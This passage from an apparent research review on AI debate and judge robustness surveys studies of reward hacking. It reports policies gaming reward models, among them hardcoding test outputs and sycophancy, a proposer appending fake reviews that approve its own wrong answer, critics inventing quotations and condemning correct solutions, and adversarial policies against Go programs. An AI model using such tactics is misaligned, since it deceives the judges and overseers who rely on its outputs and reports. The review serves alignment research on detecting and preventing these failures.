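R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is a second reward model's. The threshold is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. With λ between 8 and 12, the attacker learned to write responses that the target rated above average and the second model rated very badly.

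The researchers kept the responses on which the two reward models disagreed most and paired each with an ordinary response, which they labelled as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. Under Lyu and colleagues' scaling, we would expect roughly this delay if hardening had cut the highest exposure by a half to two-thirds. In a second setting, which used a larger reward model in place of human preferences, hardening made the best policy only slightly better, and its main benefit was that performance held up as training went on.

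However, the attacker's responses differed from those that ordinary training produced. Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times as long as they needed for the best results. They asked people to compare pairs of responses, and counted how often the reward model scored the response that people thought was worse higher than the other. Across three large reward models, this happened in 18% to 24% of pairs from the overtrained policies and 79% to 100% of pairs from the adversarial ones. In the study's synthetic setting, the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, while the adversarial policies wrote obviously bad responses, with a different flaw for each reward model.

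Both kinds of policy started from the same model and learned by reinforcement learning, so they probably differ because the researchers rewarded different things. Training the judge on the attacker's outputs still helped, which is good evidence that hardening can work even if the attack doesn't find the exploits that training would find.

Some of the benefit may not require an attack. Bukharin and colleagues also tried an earlier method that trains the reward model on responses taken at random from other prompts. In an attack test on 128 prompts, none of these mismatched responses fooled the reward model, but training on them still made it considerably more robust. Adversarial examples gave more stable training, but policies did worse when the researchers added many more than 1,000 of them, perhaps because the attacker's outputs were too similar.

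### Whether the type of attack matters

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several sources of training examples. For most of these sources, they altered each response in the training data and penalized the reward model if the altered version scored higher than the original. They then searched for edits that would make rejected responses outscore the preferred ones. The search could test up to 131,072 edited versions of a single response, more than twice the 51,200 debates in the run discussed earlier.

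The table gives the attacks' success rates against a reward model with 3 billion weights.

| Training examples | Random edits | Token swaps chosen by gradient | Token swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Token swaps chosen by gradient | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Embedding changes chosen by gradient | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
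| Unrelated sentences inserted | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training on random edits, which can be made without access to the judge, protected against random edits better than training on gradient attacks did. Training on gradient-chosen swaps was by far the best protection against such swaps. No method helped much against swaps that a language model rated as plausible in context, although the combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. Of the three attacks, these plausible swaps are probably the closest to what a policy might write.

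Tamber and colleagues used only the combined method when they trained policies, so we can't tell from their results which type of attack protected the policies. Policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference model, and another language model preferred their answers more often. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the policy trained against the more strongly hardened reward model won 45.8% of comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary one and lost 38.9%. With β = 0.01, it won 46.5% and lost 42.5%.

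Better general accuracy doesn't fully explain these gains, because the more strongly hardened reward model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting held-out preferences. But the gains are small, and there may have been little reward hacking to prevent, since even the policy trained against the ordinary reward model beat the untrained one, by 55.5% to 39.2% at β = 0.01. Staying closer to the reference model is also ambiguous evidence, because a policy does this whenever it has less to gain by moving away, whether through exploits or better answers.

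Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare attackers more directly in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a "hacker" policy to earn high scores from a frozen reward model, with a KL penalty to keep its language plausible. The hacker also had to evade an auditor, a small classifier trained to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The researchers retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs and compared the result with Bukharin and colleagues' method. In another version, they left the reward model unchanged and used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses during training.

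The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing tests by cheating, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Code gaming | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.8% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | 43.7% | 53.8% |
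| Reward model hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 36.4% | 47.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| Ordinary reward model with the auditor | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Training on the hacker's outputs reduced exploitation more than training on the outputs of Bukharin and colleagues' attacker in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Beigi and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any flaw that both models learned from the same data. The hacker could find those flaws, and its objective was much closer to that of an ordinary policy in training. Here, the attack that more closely resembled training was therefore more useful.

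Neither kind of retraining came close to solving the problem. Code gaming was still more than eight times as common as before training, even with the reward model that had learned from the hacker. Beigi and colleagues describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks every response throughout the run.

### Repairing judges that give verdicts

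Work on judges that give yes-or-no verdicts is more directly relevant to debate. Zhao and colleagues repaired such a judge after one of their training runs collapsed. They generated new training examples without an attack search, by having a language model write solutions to 20,000 problems, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling these fragments as wrong. The fragments resembled the empty openings that their policy had learned to write. They then fine-tuned new judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples.

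The repair generalized well to ten empty responses that were not in the training data. Across five benchmarks, the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human graders about as often as a similar unrepaired judge.

Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary judge training, though. The same base model accepted the empty responses 12.6% of the time before any fine-tuning and 1.1% of the time after fine-tuning on the 160,000 ordinary examples. The added fragments made more difference to the worst case. Ordinary training reduced the worst-case rate from 31.0% to 11.5%, and the fragments reduced it further to 2.9%. This further reduction is valuable because a policy needs only one exploit that works often enough.

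Lyu and colleagues found that tests like these, which use fixed responses, can be a poor guide to what a policy will exploit in training. Li and colleagues did train policies against a hardened judge. Hardening cut the number of training runs that collapsed from 5 of 10 to none on one mathematics dataset and from 3 of 10 to none on another. But they did this only with a very small policy, and reward hacking persisted in other set-ups where they had not hardened the judge.

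### When a policy finds another exploit

The most demanding version of the test skips the attack and retrains the judge on exploits that a policy found during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers had a list of the behaviors a policy had exploited, with examples of each. They paired these examples with high-scoring responses that showed none of the behaviors, and trained a new reward model to prefer the clean responses.

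The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and a policy trained against it also hacked it. The policy's scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

Policy training had itself produced the judge's training examples, so they matched the exploits such training finds about as closely as possible. Therefore, when hardening a judge against an attack's exploits fails, the attack didn't necessarily find the wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues' simulated patches had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

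Closing the exploits that developers know about can also leave a policy with worse ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies settings where a detector catches some kinds of reward hacking and misses others. When the researchers penalized the hacks that the detector caught, the policies ended up hacking at a high rate in ways that it missed. The researchers chose these settings because simple penalties were inadequate there, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. In debate, hardening a judge against gibberish might similarly leave fluent false arguments, which are more dangerous, as the exploit that earns the most reward.

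Auditing a judge throughout training makes sense even after attacks on it fail, because the attacks may just have been too weak. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a model that writes code, describes developers who took this precaution with coding environments rather than a judge. They had an attack agent look for ways to cheat in the environments, fixed what it found, and ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them. They still audited for reward hacking throughout training.

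### Obstacles to hardening a debate judge

All of these experiments trained a single policy with no opponent. In a debate, an opponent who can point out exploits also protects the judge, so hardening the judge may add less if the opponent is good at this.

Getting correct labels is a more serious obstacle. Zhao and colleagues could safely label their fragments as wrong because a first sentence almost never contains an answer. Tamber and colleagues could assume that inserting an unrelated sentence doesn't improve a response. Bukharin and colleagues relied on a low score from a second reward model, which is a good sign of poor quality in bizarre responses but not in ordinary ones. In their synthetic setting, disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for the attacker's outputs, but only −0.05 for ordinary outputs.

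None of these methods would identify a well-written argument for a false conclusion. A developer must know the conclusion is false to label the argument correctly. The developer could run the attack on questions with known answers, such as solved mathematics problems, and hope that the hardened judge does better on questions without known answers. This might work for conspicuous exploits like empty answers, which look much the same on every topic, but it is less likely to work for subtle errors that depend on the subject.

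Hardening could also make a judge reject good arguments. If the judge learns from attacks that unusual arguments are usually bad, it may rule against an honest critic whose objection is unfamiliar but correct, and training would then discourage such objections. Zhao and colleagues checked that their repair hadn't made the judge too strict with ordinary solutions. A debate judge would need a similar check on correct arguments that most people would find surprising.

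## How an opponent that learns changes what can be exploited

An attack search usually targets a judge that reads one answer and rules on it, whereas a proposer in a debate has to write an answer that still scores well after a critic replies.

### The score after the best reply

Let J(a) be the judge's score for an answer a that it reads alone, and J(a, c) its score after it has also read a critique c. An attack search looks for the wrong answer with the highest J(a). A proposer facing the strongest possible critic has a different problem:

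maximize over a: [ minimum over c of J(a, c) ]

Each answer is worth only the score it keeps after the critique that hurts it most. In training, both players are policies, so the objective becomes:

max over π_P, min over π_C: E[J(a, c)]

Here π_P is the proposer's policy, π_C is the critic's, and E averages over questions, answers and critiques. The critic's reward is 1 − J.

Suppose the proposer can choose between an exploit and a correct answer:

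| | No critic | Critic exposes the exploit | Critic also has a spurious objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Without a critic, the exploit scores slightly higher than the correct answer. When a critic exposes the exploit, the correct answer leads by 0.4. If the critic then learns a spurious objection to the correct answer, that answer's score drops back below the exploit's, even though the exploit's own score has not risen.

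Real critics succeed only some of the time. If the critic exposes the exploit in a fraction e of debates and lands the spurious objection in a fraction s, the exploit earns 0.9 − 0.6e on average and the correct answer earns 0.7 − 0.5s. Honesty pays when:

e > (0.2 + 0.5s) ÷ 0.6

With no spurious objections, the critic has to expose the exploit only a third of the time. If spurious objections work half the time, the critic has to expose the exploit 75% of the time. If they work 80% of the time, even a critic that exposes every exploit can only produce a tie.

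A critic removes some exploits but also searches for its own. Attacks on a judge that reads only answers overstate the danger from exploits that a critic can expose. To find the exploits the critic could use, an attacker would have to search for critiques that make the judge reject correct answers.

The effect of an untrained critic also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, adding a critic to an unopposed proposer cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, judges checked claims much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarize. The critics had not been trained to win, though, and were free to agree with the proposer.

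### Searching for answers that survive a critic

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment approached this max-min problem as a search, with no training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 proposals and 50 critiques of each proposal. In the longest version it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 outputs and $500 per question. The main judge, the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the proposal was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

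Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score. In a pool of N, it keeps the output ranked r from the bottom with probability:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The judge's favorite of 50 proposals has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Raising n therefore applies more optimization without generating new proposals.

For each proposal, the search first shifts weight towards the critiques that lower the judge's score most and takes the average score under those weights as the proposal's value. It then shifts weight towards the proposals with the highest values and measures how often the selected proposal is correct. Because n can differ between the roles, the researchers could optimize the proposer while leaving the critic unchanged.

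They used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). They chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, optimizing the proposer on the ten programming questions raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, because the selection overfit to the judge. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding one ordinary critique reduced the overfitting on programming and Lean, where win rates fell and accuracy rose. A rebuttal helped further on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean. Letting the proposer think for as long as the longest debates worked less well than debate on programming and the puzzles but better on Lean.

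Optimizing the critic made no measurable difference. Selecting the best of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as taking one at random on all three tasks, and the same was true of 30 further questions picked at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that critic optimization is useless, because the estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, so the method could miss a small gain, and because the proposer may not have been exploiting the judge hard enough for a better critic to matter. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques included a concrete input on which the program failed. It lowered accuracy on another question, where even the strongest critique didn't include such an input.

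In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. Much of the critic's value here may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's score.

One of the published transcripts also shows how a critique can win with a faulty argument. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. The critic tested it on a walk that starts in the middle of three points in a row. The formula gives 6 moves, and the critic objected that the answer was 4. The judge scored the proposal 0 after this critique and 0.59 after a weaker one that found no counterexample. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and each further pair of moves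 has an even chance of reaching the other, which adds 4 moves on average. A critic could presumably use an equally wrong number against a correct formula, which would be the spurious objection in the table above.

The method's main limitation is that it selects outputs separately for each question. Arcadia Alignment notes that it therefore can't be used to study generalization across questions, and that reinforcement learning may select for "universal judge-hacking", meaning behavior that fools the judge everywhere. Best-of-n selection also applies little optimization. By the bound used earlier for KL penalties, best-of-20 moves a policy by at most log 20 − 19/20, or about 2.0 nats, whereas the policies in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* had moved by 5.0 to 15.8 nats when they were regularly fooling their judges. Because the optimization was so weak, the overfitting on programming questions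 is more striking and the null result for critics is less informative.

### What changes when the critic keeps learning

Over a long training run, a proposer can learn to exploit a fixed critic's predictable behavior. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a generator that writes code or short biographies and a critic that names one thing likely to be wrong, such as a test case the code may fail or a factual claim. An external validator checks it, and the critic earns the reward if the output fails, while the generator earns it if the output passes. The objective has the same max-min form as debate, because an output passes every possible test only if it passes the one it is most likely to fail.

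When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its test cases that exposed real errors in the code fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted. The share stayed above 39% when the critic trained alongside the generator. The generator's score on a standard programming benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the one that kept training.

The biographies show that a generator can adapt to a frozen critic by stating less. With the frozen critic, it gave about 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while with a learning critic it gave 21.6. Stating less made its facts slightly more accurate (82.5% correct, compared with 81.7% with the learning critic), so accuracy alone would have favored the frozen critic.

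Kenton and colleagues also report that frozen critics did no better than no critic in preliminary debate runs. This seems to conflict with the best-of-n study, where a fixed critic was enough. The most likely explanation is that under best-of-n selection, the proposer cannot learn across questions what the critic tends to miss.

However, *RLAC* is an easier case than debate because its validator keeps the critic from being rewarded for calling a true fact false. A debate critic can be rewarded for this if the judge believes it. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's checks with random labels, the generator's accuracy dropped to 60.7%, below the 61.9% it had before training. A debate judge is normally much better than random, but the more often it accepts false objections, the less *RLAC*'s evidence for co-training applies to debate.

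A critic that learns can also stop an exploit from earning reward before the proposer has mastered it. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy collected at least 234 rewards for a pattern before the pattern counted as exploited. At a steady 6.5 rewards per step, that would take 36 steps. If a critic learned to expose the pattern by step 20, the policy would have collected only 130 rewards and might never learn to exploit the pattern. But the critic gets little practice against an exploit that the proposer rarely writes, so the exploit may have to become more common before the critic learns to expose it.

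Two learning players can also cycle through the same exploits. The critic learns to expose one exploit, so the proposer switches to another. While the critic trains against the new exploit, it stops checking for the old one, which then works again. Average rewards could stay level throughout. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters from different points in a run and saw no clear cycling, but it could still occur in longer runs or on other tasks.

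Co-training changes each debater's opponent but not the judge, which stays frozen while both debaters keep probing it. Further training may remove an exploit that works only because the critic hasn't learned the right reply. But if an exploit sways the judge whatever the other side writes, it keeps earning reward until the run ends. Sharing weights between the roles may make this worse, since anything the model learns as a critic about persuading the judge is also available to it as a proposer.

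Training against a learning opponent also protects a model best against the kinds of attack that opponent tries. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), human-readable attacks succeeded 7% to 10% of the time against a language model that had trained against a learning attacker, while a gradient attack succeeded 25% of the time.

### What self-play missed in Go

Go is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects co-training to remove exploits. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned by playing against itself. Idealized self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Self-play at KataGo's scale should have found at least the easy exploits.

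Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights or gradients, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to plan its moves. The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by getting it to pass and end the game too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

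The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to be superhuman. Against one that examined ten million, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

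The adversary beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, as in rock, paper, scissors. Self-play did little to correct KataGo's blind spot, because its opponent had the same blind spot and gained nothing by steering games towards it. Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo exposed the blind spot, which self-play between two co-adapting players had not done.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites this Go attack, but the attack bears only indirectly on debate. The rules of Go determine the winner without error, so the weakness was in a player, not a judge. The closest equivalent in debate is a critic that never learns the winning objection. To check for such gaps, Buhl and colleagues suggest further training against a fixed opponent, which is essentially what Wang and colleagues did to KataGo. KataGo had looked superhuman by every ordinary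 measure, but it failed this check badly.

The result is more worrying for the judge, because the adversary succeeded by learning from thousands of games against a target that didn't change. A frozen debate judge doesn't change either, and two debaters learn from its verdicts throughout training. Debaters also usually have an easier start than the adversary did. The adversary would have lost almost every early game against full-strength KataGo, so it had to train against weaker versions first, while debaters usually face a judge that already accepts some wrong answers.

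### Later attempts at robust Go programs

KataGo's developers responded to these 2022 results that December by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses, training new adversaries against each.

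| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Self-play from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

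The nine-round defense is the closest to co-training. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new defender. With a modest amount of search, each defender generally beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, partly because its training data still included games from earlier rounds. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models learn only from newly generated outputs, so a debate critic trained with one might not keep its old defenses as well.

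The defenders did not generalize. New adversaries beat them with slightly different rings, which a human player would find no harder to handle. The one that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the defender's compute. The defense did increase the compute needed for attacks, and that same adversary won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, while finding new attacks took a lot. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defense. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

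Since the transformer was vulnerable too, they suspect that self-play is the cause. A player that only meets an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may learn to play in a way that works against that opponent but fails against others. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. Debate training with one model in both roles has the same weakness, because a proposer and critic with the same weights will tend to overlook the same flaws. Using critics from different models might help, but it would take more computing resources. Kenton and colleagues note that even giving the two debaters separate weights would double the memory that training needs.

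## What debaters trained by reinforcement learning have learned to do

A few research groups have trained language models to win debates and then read what the models wrote. Their results show directly which tactics the models learned and whether those tactics resemble what an attack search produces. Most of this evidence dates from 2026 and concerns competition mathematics, where the judge's mistakes are easy to count.

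### Early self-play on reading comprehension

The first positive result came from debates about short stories, a different kind of task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to argue over multiple-choice questions about the stories. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. For each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, estimated how confident each would leave the judge, and trained the model to prefer the better one. This method learns from stored comparisons, so it is related to the reinforcement learning used since, but not the same.

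Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An earlier project at Anthropic, which planned to train the judge extensively on questions with known answers, found no significant gain.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. The consultants got better at persuading the judge, but the judge got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultants quoted less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. When GPT-4o was added as a second judge, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, while the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51, so the consultants had probably learned tricks that worked on one judge.

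Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge arguments for both answers. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment also can't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

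### Training a proposer with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer. Their problems resemble those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of training.

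Proposers were trained in three ways. One worked alone and was rewarded according to the judge's verdict, one faced a critic, and one was rewarded for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

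Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two. The gain is only two points. The paper estimates a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The runs differed more after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop a run, so the plateau is more useful than the slightly higher peak.

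To track hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Wrongly rejecting answers lowers the score, as does wrongly accepting them. The score fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer in debate.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This complicates the comparison, because slower learning would delay hacking even if the critic did nothing. Slower learning can't be the whole explanation, since the debate runs reached a higher peak. A run without a critic at the same learning rate would show how much of the delay the critic caused.

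### What the proposer learned on its own

The proposer without a critic found several ways to win with wrong answers. It wrote authoritatively, used unjustified shortcuts to skip the hard parts of problems, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. It also added commentary in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, approving its own solution. About 90% of its answers included such commentary 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

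In one transcript, the problem is about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, the number of possible sets of letters left over from the first seven. It had assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch, before any more typing. But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon, and counting those cases gives 704. After its solution, the proposer wrote a long series of imagined reviews saying the logic was sound, and the judge voted for it.

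The prompt may have encouraged this tactic. According to the prompt, the proposer had to convince a judge, an opponent named Bob would look for errors, and winning would bring a reward. These instructions would naturally lead a model to write about the judge and Bob, even in runs where Bob never appears. The tactic was therefore probably more common at the start of training than it would have been under a plainer prompt.

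The judge's behavior changed as the proposer changed, even though the judge's weights stayed fixed. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to protect the judge without a critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, which then fell faster. In a blog post about the work, they say that every policy they trained alone against the judge learned to hack it. They suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it.

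### How critics win

With the standard judge and a limit of 100 words, the critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

Some of the debates went as the method's designers would want. In one, the proposer had to minimize an expression and found its answer at a boundary value that no actual numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and ruled correctly. In another, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

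The critic's instructions made little difference to what it learned. By default, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution learned the same behavior, because winning brought both critics more reward.

The proposer also learned to ignore its instructions when the reward favored honesty. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told proposers to give convincing wrong answers. The proposers complied at first, and a few revealed in their answers that they were supposed to be wrong. With training, they soon went back to solving the problems, and their peak accuracy was similar to that of ordinary proposers. Once training got going, the designers' wishes had little influence on either role compared with what the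 judge rewarded.

Bluffing became much more common when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Almost all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, but when the proposer could reply, the judge went back to looking at mathematical details, even though the proposer used capitals and accusations too. The proposer's first answers were nearly as accurate as in the ordinary debates with the stronger judge.

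This last result matters because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of guilt. On that view, a lying critic is acceptable as long as the proposer's answers improve. They were still disappointed by the critic's "silly, surface level" attempts at persuasion. I think this view overlooks their own main reason for using debate, which is that rewarding bad behavior in training might make a model misbehave more generally. The proposer and critic share weights, so rewarding the critic for bluffing also changes the model that users will get.

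### Learning to convince the judge of the truth

The critic learned easily to win by being verbose, but learning to win by telling the truth was much harder. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on whether the judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument.

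The critic could therefore learn to recognize a wrong solution without learning to convince the judge that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to persuade, but they didn't investigate further. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the first explanation, since it finds that learning through debate is brittle when the verifier's feedback is noisy. It also finds that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

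The original case for debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. These runs are some evidence against this assumption for this judge, but the comparison is imperfect because the truthful critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, whereas an ordinary critic only attacks.

### Better proposals, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which debate also improved the proposer but the judge did much worse. The experiment used the harder questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct was both proposer and critic, and the judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic replied once in the short version of the debate, and in the long version the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again.

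With Llama as the judge, the proposers in both versions became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on correct answers. With Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, since Qwen had been close to perfect from the start and a critic could improve little on it.

In the long debates with Llama, however, the judge's share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, or about 25,600 debates, mostly because the judge had begun rejecting correct solutions. The Qwen judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

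The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, usually as incomplete or as falling short of a proof. In the long debates it also learned to agree with the proposal at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Proposals improved even though the judge rejected most good ones, because training responds only to differences in reward between proposals for the same question. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, accepts 20% and 5%. Correct proposals still earn 0.15 more than wrong ones on average, so training still favors them, though the signal is less than a third as large. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the differences would vanish and the proposer would stop learning.

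The accuracy gain is tentative, because the plotted results come from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the proposer without a critic. The evidence for the critic's behavior is stronger, because the behavior appeared with both judges and follows from the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the proposal and always let it speak last. The researchers suggest penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides submit closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust game or just lead to subtler failures.

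### Why the experiments disagree

Debate protected the judge in one experiment, but the judge got steadily worse in the other. In explaining the difference, Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the questions. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why the researchers had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy questions leave an honest critic few errors to point out. If 95% of proposals are correct, a critic that never misleads the judge can win at most 5% of debates, compared with 25% when 75% of proposals are correct.

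The critic also had more opportunity to bluff in the MATH debates. Each turn could run to several hundred words, against at most 150 in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, and the critic spoke last in the long version. Kenton and colleagues had the proposer speak last whenever they added a third turn. Their own runs without a length limit failed in much the same way as the MATH debates, but more severely, with accuracy collapsing during training. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest, since both found that a critic with few restrictions learns to win by fooling the judge.

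A second disagreement is about whether the critic has to learn. Frozen critics did not help in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, but a fixed critic was often enough in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n study. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning |
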